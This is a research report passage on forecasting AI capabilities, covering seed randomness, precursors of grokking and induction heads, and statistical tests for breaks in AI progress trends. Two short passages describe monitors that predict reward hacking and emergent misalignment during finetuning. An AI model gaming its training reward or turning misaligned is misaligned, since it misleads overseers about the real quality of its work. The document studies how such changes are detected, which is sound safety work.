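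*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ten complete training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. When the task was to repeat an earlier sequence, some runs of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. The larger models also learned the task earlier on average. The paper links each success to particular attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on.

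Most studies of scaling train one model per size, and randomness of this kind can make their results very misleading. Suppose the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Someone who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean jump, with failures up to some size and successes at every larger size, and the position of the jump is largely luck. There is a 41% chance that a success is followed by a failure at the next size, which would look as if the larger model had lost the ability. In the remaining 2%, all five models fail or all five succeed. None of these results shows that the chance of success rises steadily by 20 percentage points per size.

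Repeating the small runs with different seeds makes that rise measurable. At a size where 10% of runs succeed, 22 runs have a 90% chance of showing the ability at least once. The share of successful seeds could then serve as a precursor, because it starts to climb while most runs still fail. Snell and colleagues fitted their forecasts to checkpoints of a single 3-billion-parameter run, which doesn't show how other seeds would have turned out.

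Developers can afford to repeat training runs only for small models, and they usually train their largest model once. Even someone who knew exactly what fraction of runs at that size acquire an ability could therefore give only a probability for that run. If the run doesn't produce a dangerous ability, another run at the same size still might. For example, if 30% of runs at some size acquire a dangerous ability, and five developers each train one such model independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the models acquires it.

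## Experiments within a single training run

Within a single training run, researchers can examine the network's internals as well as its test scores. They can also set up small runs in which the network never gains an ability, which lets them count false alarms as well as correct warnings.

### How a smooth loss hides a sudden ability

The number that developers watch most closely during training is the loss, which is an average over all tokens. If tokens of kind *k* make up a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of the text and have an average loss ℓ<sub>k</sub>, the total is

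$$L(t) = \sum_k w_k\,\ell_k(t)$$

Suppose a model learns an ability within a few training steps, and this cuts its loss from 5 nats to 1 on the one token in 10,000 where the ability matters. The average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0004 nats. If random differences between batches of text move the measured loss by 0.01 nats, the drop will be too small to notice. Thousands of such drops at different times add up to a smooth curve.

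The derivative of the loss has the same weakness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, explains that a transition produces a peak in the derivative only if it is large enough to affect overall performance. Most transitions are too small, so a flat derivative is not evidence against a transition.

The separate drops become visible in a small enough task. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer model to map 16 input bits to 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of the inputs. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the model learned which three inputs determined another output. Models with different random seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times.

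In other experiments, a transition may show up only in a measure designed to detect it. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Its loss curves looked unremarkable, but counts of correct and incorrect words, together with word lengths, showed an abrupt change as the output went from fragments to coherent words.

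### Grokking

The best-studied sudden change within a run is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues first reported in *Grokking* (2022). A small network memorizes its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones. Long afterwards, it abruptly starts to get the new ones right.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens during the delay before a network generalizes, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a network on 30% of all possible pairs to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The trained network represented each number as a set of rotations around a circle, at five frequencies, and added two numbers by combining their rotations.

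Knowing this, the researchers could measure how much of the method was already present earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured the loss on the training examples. This should barely raise the loss of a network that has memorised the answers, but greatly raise the loss of one that relies on rotations. This "excluded loss" began to rise after about 1,400 passes through the data and kept rising until about 9,400, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss fell sharply only after that, as weight decay (a penalty that shrinks a network's parameters) removed what was left of the memorised answers.

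A trend in the excluded loss would therefore have revealed the build-up thousands of steps early, but Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the trained network before they knew which frequencies to remove. They also say they had no way to predict when the transition would happen.

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, looked for a sign that doesn't require this knowledge. They trained networks with many combinations of learning rate (the size of each update) and weight decay, and measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps. The settings with early oscillations resembled those in which the network had generalised by step 10,000. This measurement could help researchers stop unpromising runs early, but it predicts only whether grokking will happen, not when. High learning rates also increased the oscillations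 without leading to grokking.

Two later signals do come with lead times. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over the available directions:

$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \log p_k}{\log d}$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the variation along direction *k*, and *d* is the number of directions. The value is 1 if the activity is spread evenly and 0 if it all lies along one direction. In ten runs out of ten it fell below 0.609 before grokking, on average 1,020 steps before. But networks of a simpler design showed the same fall and never grokked, so the signal would have given false alarms there. The critical value was also different on another task, at 0.655, so a monitor might have to see a task grok once before anyone knew where to set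 the alarm.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses the fact that the order of training updates can affect the result. The method updates one copy of the network on batch A and then batch B, updates another copy in the opposite order, and measures how far apart they end up. It raises an alarm when this distance, suitably scaled, passes a fixed floor and is ten times its starting value. The alarm came before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked on a task about nested brackets, and in 11 of the 12 that grokked on a task that turned commands into actions. Another candidate signal changed before grokking on the bracket task but after it on the command task.

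Xu's lead times on the command task grew faster than the runs themselves, roughly as

$$\Delta t = 0.149\; t_{\text{grok}}^{\,1.18}$$

A long lead doesn't make the predicted date precise. By this formula, a run that groks at step 10,000 has a lead of about 7,800 steps, and one that groks at step 20,000 has a lead of about 17,700. Both alarms go off at around step 2,200 or 2,300, so the time of the alarm alone can't distinguish the two runs.

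Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all evidence of this kind is retrospective. Researchers find a precursor in a finished run and trace it backwards through the saved checkpoints. This can cause the same selection error as studying only lakes whose ecosystems collapsed.

### Induction heads and their precursor

Grokking almost always occurs in small, closed problems that a network sees repeatedly. Language models also go through an abrupt transition, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied in 34 models. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds the previous occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the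 next "Mrs".

This takes two heads in different layers. First, a previous-token head adds to each token a record of the one before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head can then search for a token marked this way. Because the second step depends on the first, the previous-token head is a natural precursor. A model with only one layer normally can't form the circuit.

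Induction heads appeared in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same window, the advantage models got from more context rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. Because so much text contains repetition, this transition, unlike most, is visible as a small bump in the total loss. Someone tracking the derivative of the loss would see the transition only while it was happening.

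When Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token step into the architecture, one-layer models acquired the ability and larger models acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that the precursor influences when the ability appears.

The timing also depends on how developers set up the run. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of updates before induction heads emerge is

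$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where *B* is the number of text passages per update, *C* is their length in tokens and *T* is a constant. Doubling *B* cuts the number of updates by about 23%, although the model reads about 55% more text before the transition. Predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986, in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. This forecast uses neither a level nor a slope, and a developer can make it before training starts.

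Aoyama and colleagues found that model size made no significant difference to when induction heads began to form. In the repetition task of Baherwani and colleagues, larger models learned earlier. Both results could be correct, because Baherwani and colleagues included smaller models and recorded a different event, the first time a model gave the right answer.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether attention patterns explain the randomness between seeds. They took the last checkpoint before a model could do a task and replaced the attention patterns in the 16 most important heads with those from the next checkpoint, when it could. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model had mainly lacked the right attention patterns. In the repetition task, the model needed both a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern. Sparse patterns over long contexts were especially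 hard to learn. When the researchers pushed a model towards the right pattern in a synthetic task, it learned smoothly and almost immediately.

Most of these checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, which is too coarse for a forecaster to tell which pattern formed first or by how much.

### Thirty runs with the same configuration

A formula based on the configuration predicts the same date for the jump in every run that shares that configuration. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, asked whether a precursor can predict the remaining differences between such runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, varying only the random seed.

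A model counted as having the ability once two consecutive measurements showed it predicting repeated random sequences at least 2 nats better than it would have without the repetition. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer passed a score of 0.10. Howe compared it with two alternatives:

| Signal | Rank correlation with arrival time | Median lead |
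|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score passes 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls below 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early rise in copying ability | −0.03 | – |

A rank correlation of 1 means the signal put all 30 runs in the right order. The loss ordered the runs as well as the precursor did. Howe chose the loss threshold with hindsight to give it the best chance, but its alarm still came when the transition was already under way, and in the worst case 25 steps after the event. Howe had planned to compare the signals by correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake, because a nowcast, which only detects a transition already under way, can also score well.

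In Howe's experiment, the choice of variable mattered more than whether the rule used its level or its trend. The precursor alarm and the loss alarm both used levels, yet one gave about twenty times as much notice as the other. The early rise in copying was a trend in the very ability being forecast, but it gave no information about when the jump would come. The experiment doesn't show whether the precursor's slope would have given an even earlier warning, because Howe's rule used only its level.

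Howe used 15 of the runs to measure how much the lead varied, and predicted that the ability would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was correct for all 15 of the other runs. The predicted range was 300 steps wide, about a sixth of the 1,750-step range expected from the configuration alone.

### Blind tests and a rule that transfers

Howe then fixed the rule in a public record and tried it on new runs:

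| What changed | Forecast of arrival | Correct intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time | 5 of 5 |

The last test needed a different rule because Howe had meanwhile found out how to break the first one. Halving the learning rate stretched the gap between alarm and event by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size stretched it by 2.35. But the gap stayed a similar fraction of the whole. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event, so

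$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19\; t_{\text{alarm}}$$

This rule still works when learning speed changes, but it is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, the original rule gives a window of 300 steps, from 6,325 to 6,625. The new one gives a window of 1,375 steps, from 6,105 to 7,480, which is not much narrower than the spread of the original 30 runs. The new rule is most useful when nobody knows in advance how fast a new configuration will learn. It also requires a history of measurements, because a single measurement can show that the precursor has passed 0.10 but not when.

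Altogether, 24 of 25 blind forecasts were correct. With so few tests, the true success rate could be as low as about 82%. Nobody has explained why the alarm comes at about five-sixths of the way.

Howe examined seven series of checkpoints from three families of public models, and in each family the precursor again passed its threshold before the ability arrived. One OLMo-2 model had the precursor but no sign of the ability after 1 billion tokens, and had the ability by the next checkpoint examined, after 21 billion. Checkpoints that far apart can confirm the order of events but can't be used to test a forecast. All five Pythia series made the jump at the same checkpoint, as the formula of Aoyama and colleagues would suggest, since they shared a batch size and context length.

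### Blocked runs and false alarms

A precursor that always comes before an ability may also appear when the ability never develops. Howe tested for this with runs in which induction could not develop, either because the text contained no repetition or because the model had only one layer. In the original language, none of these 15 runs set off the alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even in the text without repetition, but it had no use there and its score never rose above 0.061.

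Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. This made the head useful in its own right, and the precursor alone raised a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. Howe then required a second signal at the same measurement, an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the blocked runs. In the ten runs where induction did develop, it ranked the arrival times perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

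The early behaviour is therefore useful as a check, although it did not help with timing in the first experiment. A previous-token head shows that one part of the circuit exists, and a small amount of copying shows that the model is using that part to copy. Across all the experiments, the properly combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

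Several predictors of grokking had failed the same kind of test. Howe studied 466 runs, on modular arithmetic and on images of handwritten digits, some with interventions that changed the timing of grokking by a factor of up to about 100. On ordinary digit runs, a predictor that combined several measures gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the wait for grokking. It failed on the runs with interventions. The predictor relied on the overall size of the network's parameters to limit false alarms, and the interventions broke the link between that size and grokking. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was more prone to false alarms.

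In modular arithmetic, no predictor worked at a false-alarm rate of 5%, because some blocked runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before grokking. A probe that needed no labelled answers seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but fresh runs showed that it had mostly been detecting Howe's interventions. Thresholds fitted to one kind of task also failed on the other, so a developer that changes its training recipe would have to test its monitor again.

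### From small models to large ones

Howe's positive results concern one ability, induction, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Olsson and colleagues had already identified a precursor of induction, but for most abilities that worry safety teams, nobody knows which internal structure to watch. Developers of the largest models also lack repeated runs that would show how long before an ability its precursor usually appears, and blocked runs for measuring false alarms. Howe suggests that they could create blocked runs by removing the training data that an ability needs.

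Even a perfect precursor might give little warning in calendar time. Olsson and colleagues estimate that induction heads form perhaps 1–2% of the way through a large model's training. If training takes 100 days and the ability arrives after a day and a half, an alarm raised 84.3% of the way through that day and a half would come less than six hours before the ability. If the same fraction held for an ability that arrived on day 60, the alarm would come about nine days before it, but no one has tested whether the fraction holds.

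Researchers have begun to monitor risk factors in the same way. Barez and colleagues describe a model that predicts reward hacking, in which an AI system finds ways to score highly in training while the real quality of its work falls. The model uses measures such as the diversity of the system's output and has an AUC of 0.82, but AUC doesn't measure how far in advance the model predicts reward hacking.

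*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports lead times. Emergent misalignment occurs when finetuning on narrow but harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The monitor estimates the rate of such behaviour from the model's internal state and raises an alarm when the estimate reaches 6%. In 24 test runs, both the estimate and the observed rate reached 6%. The alarm came before the observed rate reached that level in four of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four, for a median lead of zero steps. It never went off in runs that stayed harmless throughout. The monitor mostly detects the change as it happens, but a developer can still use it to stop the finetuning and return to an earlier checkpoint before anyone else uses the model.

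## Detecting a break in a time series, and tests on simulated data

Howe could train the same small model thirty times, but there is only one record of released AI systems, and it gains a handful of important points a year. Anyone testing whether the pace of progress has changed must work from that one short series. Economists and factory engineers have long had the same problem. Economists mostly test a finished series for past breaks, while engineers update a running score after each new measurement.

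### One score above the trend

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, its scores have followed a straight line, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The newest model scores 6 points above the line. This may be a fluke, a one-off step, or the result of a slope that rose by 12 points a year just after the previous release. The explanations differ only in what they predict for later models:

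| Explanation | This release | Next release | The one after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluke | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Level break | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Slope break | +6 | +12 | +18 |

The team can usually tell from one more release whether the score was a fluke. If it sets the threshold at 3, halfway between 0 and 6, measurement error will put the next score on the wrong side about 7% of the time.

Measuring the new slope takes longer. With *n* releases since the break, spaced Δ years apart, and an error of *s* in each score, the standard error of the slope is

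$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

In the example this is 5.7 points a year with two releases, 2.8 with three and 1.8 with four. If the slope has doubled from 10 points a year to 20, the increase could still be due to chance with two releases, but it is fairly clear with three. The team therefore needs two more releases after the high one, which takes a year. If the slope has risen only from 10 to 15, the team needs three after the high one. A developer that released ten models a year would need eight to detect the doubling, but would have them within about eight months. All these figures assume that the team knows the old slope exactly, so real series need more points.

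### Fitting a line that can bend

Segmented regression uses the equation from the beginning of the report, with a step *s* and a change of slope *c* at a date τ. For each possible date, a program finds the line, step and change of slope that minimize the sum of squared errors. It then keeps the date with the smallest sum.

Some versions leave out the step and force the two halves of the line to meet, which can make a step look like an acceleration. For example, twelve quarterly scores might rise by 5 points a year without any noise, except that the last three are 10 points above that trend. The best-fitting bent line without a step bends at the eighth score and then rises by 17 points a year, a slope ratio of 3.4, although the underlying rate never changed. With a step term, the program finds a step of 10 points and no change in slope.

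A line with a break always fits at least as well as a single line because it has more adjustable parts. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for each of them:

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{SSR}}{n}\right) + p\ln n$$

where *n* is the number of scores, SSR the sum of squared errors and *p* the number of adjustable parts. The model with the lower BIC wins. With 20 scores, a bend adds two parts, its date and the change of slope, so it has to cut the squared errors by 26% to be worth including. A bend with a step has to cut them by 36%.

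Epoch AI used the BIC to choose between a straight line and a line with one bend. It also tried separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which allows for a step. To compare these with six other curves, it fitted each curve to the earlier scores, checked its predictions for the following months, then added one more score and repeated this. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead. A curve that bends to follow noise will do badly on this test. Ge and colleagues had too few models to hold any back, so they compared their S-curve with an exponential by how well each fitted the scores used to estimate it, which doesn't penalise a curve for following noise.

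### Why searching for the date changes the test

If an analyst suspects a break on a particular date before looking at the data, the standard tool is the Chow test. It compares the squared errors of a single line with those of separate lines before and after the date:

$$F = \frac{(\text{SSR}_{\text{one}} - \text{SSR}_{\text{two}})/k}{\text{SSR}_{\text{two}}/(n-m)}$$

Here *k* is the number of coefficients that may change, and *m* is the total number in the two-line model. A large *F* is evidence of a break.

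Analysts usually choose the break date because the data seem to bend there. In effect, they pick the largest of many *F* values, which is often high even when nothing has changed. In 1993, the economist Donald Andrews worked out how high that value has to be to indicate a break. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) uses a closely related statistic and gives a threshold of 12.16 for a change in one coefficient at the 1% significance level when the analyst searches over dates. The threshold would be 6.63 for a date fixed in advance.

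Even the corrected threshold is too lenient in small samples. Hansen tested a model of US economic growth from 1960 to 2011 and got a *p*-value of 0.008, which seems like strong evidence of a break. Comparing the result with simulated data that had no break raised the *p*-value to 0.106.

AI series are far shorter than that, and Andrews's thresholds also assume that the explanatory variables fluctuate around a stable level, which calendar time doesn't do. Generating a threshold from the series itself is safer. *TasteVal* (2026) does this for a measure of how efficiently AI systems use computing power in research experiments. It calculates *F* at every release date with at least three models on each side and takes the largest value. It then does the same for 3,000 artificial series, made by scattering the original errors at random around a single line. If few of these series produce an *F*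 as large as the real one, the break is unlikely to be a result of searching across many dates.

Uncertainty about the date of the break also makes the estimated slope less certain. *TasteVal* puts the doubling time after its break at 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Holding the date fixed narrows the interval to 2.3 to 4.8, which makes the new rate look better known than it is.

A series may also have more than one break. Progress might speed up for a year and then return to its old rate, and a test for a single break can miss both changes. In 1998 the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed tests for several breaks. One tests for any number of breaks up to a chosen maximum, and another adds breaks one at a time until the next no longer improves the fit enough. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend starting with the first, because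 the second often stops too early. They also report simulations in which the one-at-a-time tests estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did.

### Recent breaks are the hardest to find

Analysts usually exclude the first and last 15% of a series from the search for a break, because a line through very few points can have almost any slope. In a series of 20 releases, this means they can't detect a break among the last three, the releases a safety team would care about most.

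Searching for a break closer to the end of a series produces more false alarms. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, simulated 652 months of data without a break. A test that should have given false alarms 5% of the time gave them 5.9% of the time when the search excluded the usual 15% of the data at each end, and 8.6% when it excluded 5%. With only 120 months of data, the rate was about 9% even when the search excluded 20% at each end.

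In 2003, Andrews designed another test for recent breaks. It fits one line to the whole series, measures how far the last few points lie from it, and compares this with the errors in earlier stretches of the same length. van Norden simulated how soon the test would detect a change in Canadian productivity growth, which averaged 1.4% a year. If growth doubled, the test needed about six quarters to have an even chance of detecting the change. If growth rose by half, it needed about five years. These simulations gave the test the correct date of the break, so detection would take longer in practice.

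The American productivity revival of the 1990s took about as long to recognise. Economists now generally date it to the middle of the decade, but van Norden cites research showing that forecasters barely changed their long-run estimates until 1999, then raised them sharply in 2000.

### Monitoring releases as they arrive

A safety team can't wait for a complete series. The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for monitoring factories. The team first turns each new score into a standardised surprise *z*, which is its distance above the predicted trend divided by the usual size of the errors. It then updates a running sum:

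$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The allowance *k* makes the sum drift back to zero when the surprises are small, and an alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold *h*. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, six releases might give these results:

| Release | Surprise | Running sum | Probability of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 35% |
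| 5 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 86% |

The alarm comes at release 6, the fourth high score in a row. No single score is more than two standard deviations above the trend, so a rule that looked at each release separately and required three would have stayed silent. (The last column comes from a different method, explained below.)

The best allowance is half the shift that the team wants to detect, according to the course slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026). Suppose a break raises the average surprise from 0 to δ. For normally distributed errors, the logarithm of how much more probable a surprise *z* is after the break than before it is

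$$\delta z - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \delta\left(z - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

Each step of the CUSUM therefore adds evidence for a break, measured in units of δ. With an allowance of 0.5, the chart detects a shift of one standard deviation sooner than any other chart with the same average time between false alarms.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control* reports that, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, a chart that checks for shifts in both directions gives a false alarm once in 465 observations on average and takes about 10 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation. At ten releases a year, this is a false alarm about every 46 years and a delay of about one year. Lowering the threshold to 4 cuts the delay to about eight releases but produces a false alarm roughly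 every 17 years.

After a slope break, the surprises keep growing. If the slope doubles from 10 points a year to 20, with ten releases a year and errors of 2 points, the average surprises are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The sum passes 4 at the fifth release, after six months. With errors of 4 points, it passes 4 at the eighth. In both cases the team has to keep measuring against the old trend, because refitting it after every release moves the line towards the new scores and shrinks the surprises.

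A CUSUM also can't distinguish a breakthrough from a faulty test based on a single high score. In this example, a surprise of 4.6 sets off the alarm at once in either case. The team could wait for another release before acting, but it would lose some lead time.

### The probability that a break has occurred

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) estimates the run length, which is the time since the last break. With each new measurement, the run length grows by one, or drops to zero if a break has occurred. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length, and raises the probability of a run length if the data since that break predicted the new measurement well. It also needs an assumption about how often breaks occur.

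The probabilities in the table come from a simplified version, which assumes that a break raises the average surprise by one standard deviation and that each release has a 2% chance of bringing a break. The probability passes 50% at release 5, one release before the CUSUM alarm. If the chance per release is 0.2% instead, the same six scores give a final probability of 37%. With so few scores, the result depends heavily on what the team believed beforehand.

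The standard algorithm assumes that measurements between breaks are independent and vary around a constant average, as *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) points out. Capability scores keep rising even between breaks, so a team has to apply the algorithm to the differences between measured and predicted scores, or fit a separate sloping line to each stretch between breaks.

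The probabilities can also change long after the event. Van Norden describes a model that estimates the probability that American productivity is in a phase of slow growth. In September 2006, its estimate for early 2006 was well under 10%. By December 2008, its estimate for the same quarter was over 95%, and fifteen months later it was under 60%.

### Simulated accelerations in AI

Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated AI histories in which they knew whether progress had sped up. In their example settings, 600 models appear at random dates over ten years. Capability rises in a straight line until the start of 2027, when the slope increases. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the detector uses only scores between 5% and 95%.

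The researchers estimated each model's capability from these scores, as they do for real models. They then fitted a line with one bend, mainly to frontier models, and let the program choose the date of the bend. If the slope ratio passed a set threshold, the detector reported an acceleration.

The delay of two to three months mentioned earlier applies when the slope doubles, noise is moderate and all models speed up. Noise had the largest effect on the delay, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only some did.

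Noise lengthens detection time by about as much as theory predicts. If models arrive at a steady rate, the standard error of a slope measured over a period *T* is proportional to σ/*T*<sup>3/2</sup>, where σ is the noise. The time needed to detect a given change of slope is therefore proportional to σ<sup>2/3</sup>, so an eightfold increase in noise should make detection take four times as long.

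In the simulations, the size of the acceleration made little difference to how soon the detector found it. The detector found a fourfold acceleration slightly sooner than either a doubling or an eightfold one. Ho and colleagues call this surprising. An eightfold acceleration adds seven times as much to the slope as a doubling does, so by the reasoning above, the detector should find it in about a quarter of the time. False alarms may partly explain the result, because a detector that often reports an acceleration when there is none will also report some real ones early by luck, whatever their size.

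The test conditions favoured the detector. Simulated progress followed a line with one bend, the shape that the detector fits, and the tests stayed the same throughout. The formula in the appendix also adds noise to capability only before the acceleration. If the code did the same, detection was easier than it would be in practice. The finding of two to three months is therefore best treated as optimistic. Some settings also differ between the main text and the appendix, such as whether 25% or 10% of models speed up in the narrower scenario.

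### What an alarm is worth

The detector's false-alarm rate averaged 38% but ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues don't report which conditions produced which rate, so a team can't look up the rate that applies to its own data.

The earlier example, in which fewer than one alarm in four was real, is one case of a general formula. If π is the share of periods with a real acceleration, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

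$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table gives the results for a detector that catches every real acceleration:

| False-alarm rate | If 10% of periods have an acceleration | If 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 44% | 75% |
| 38% | 23% | 53% |
| 54% | 17% | 44% |

At the average rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of an acceleration by 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who thought an acceleration unlikely should still think so after the alarm.

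Running the detector repeatedly makes false alarms more common. If a team ran it four times on independent data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 85%. Successive runs share most of their data, so the actual chance is between 38% and 85%.

A second signal helps if its errors are independent of the first signal's errors. If both have a false-alarm rate of 38%, they will both give a false alarm in 14% of periods without an acceleration, as in the top row of the table. But two capability indices that score the same models aren't independent. A fluke in one may well appear in the other, so a team would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as how fast research is moving inside a developer.

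The detector's rule is also crude because it compares the slope ratio with a fixed threshold without accounting for the ratio's uncertainty, and a slope measured over a few months is very uncertain. In their real data, Ho and colleagues found a ratio just below their threshold of 2, which counted as no detection. They call the method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from research on sequential testing, which includes the CUSUM. A team could also set the threshold as *TasteVal* does, by simulating many series without a break and choosing a value that few of them exceed.

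### How AI data can imitate or hide a break

The frontier contains few models, especially in the early years. Ho and colleagues leave models from before 2023 out of their main analysis because the data are sparse. Including them lowers the estimated rate of progress from 0.55 units a year to 0.42. Epoch AI found no acceleration in one coding index, but it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models and warns that so short a record gives little power to detect one.

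Ceilings on benchmarks can hide progress. Suppose 5% of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, so that a perfect model scores 95%. On the S-curve used for the ECI, with a benchmark slope of 1, a model whose capability is 4 units above the test's difficulty should score 98.2%, and a model 5 units above it should score 99.3%. With the faulty questions, they score about 93.3% and 94.4%. Converting these scores back to capability gives a gain of 0.19 units instead of 1. When a harder test replaces this one, the measured rate of progress rises to the true rate, which looks like an acceleration.

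Changes in the tests can have a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500. Many of the scores that Ho and colleagues use come from outside sources, which often don't give every model the same scaffold.

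Revisions can also change scores from years earlier. In the Canadian data, van Norden found strong evidence of a change in productivity growth in 1999. That evidence persisted until statisticians revised the figures in May 2002, then disappeared. An AI index that estimates all models and benchmarks together has the same weakness, because each new set of results can shift the scores of old models. Van Norden's remedy was to repeat the test on every published version of the data, which shows whether a break comes from new observations or from changes to old ones.

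Release dates complicate the detection of breaks because they depend on business decisions as well as technical progress. Suppose a developer finishes training a model every six months, each 5 points better than the last, which is 10 points a year. It used to wait nine months before releasing a model, but it cuts the wait by two months for each of the next three. Those models come out four months apart, so the public sees progress at 15 points a year, although the developer is still improving its models at 10. Once the wait stops shrinking, the public rate returns to 10, and scores stay 5 points above the old trend line.

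The opposite error, detecting a real break late, is more dangerous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scenario in which progress speeds up inside laboratories while outsiders see little until the developers deploy their systems. A break test on release dates would then detect the change late, however well it was designed.

Analysts who don't know the training dates can plot one measure against another instead of against time. *TasteVal* compares its efficiency measure with the ECI and still finds a break. Efficiency used to double with every 15.7 points of ECI and now doubles with every 4.6. A change in release delays can't explain this break, because it shifts the date of both measures equally for each model.

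## What the record of released AI systems shows

AI progress sped up in 2024 on both of the main general measures, the ECI and METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found the speedup when they ran their detector on real scores. Epoch AI then looked for a change in slope in METR's time horizons and in the public ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025.

| Measure | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio | Date of bend |
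|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' original scale | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| ECI | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | – | – | 1.4 | October 2024 |

The first two rows use much the same benchmark scores, so they are little more than one finding. Epoch AI's bend in the ECI is also based on only 17 record-setting models. Adding the bend lowered the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0, which corresponds to odds of 5.7 to 1 in its favour. Someone who started with even odds would then be 85% confident that the slope had changed. The size and date of the change are less certain, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

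### Why the bend comes before reasoning models

Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the acceleration, but OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated change in slope. Part of this gap comes from Epoch AI's method, which fitted a line that could change slope but could not jump to a new level.

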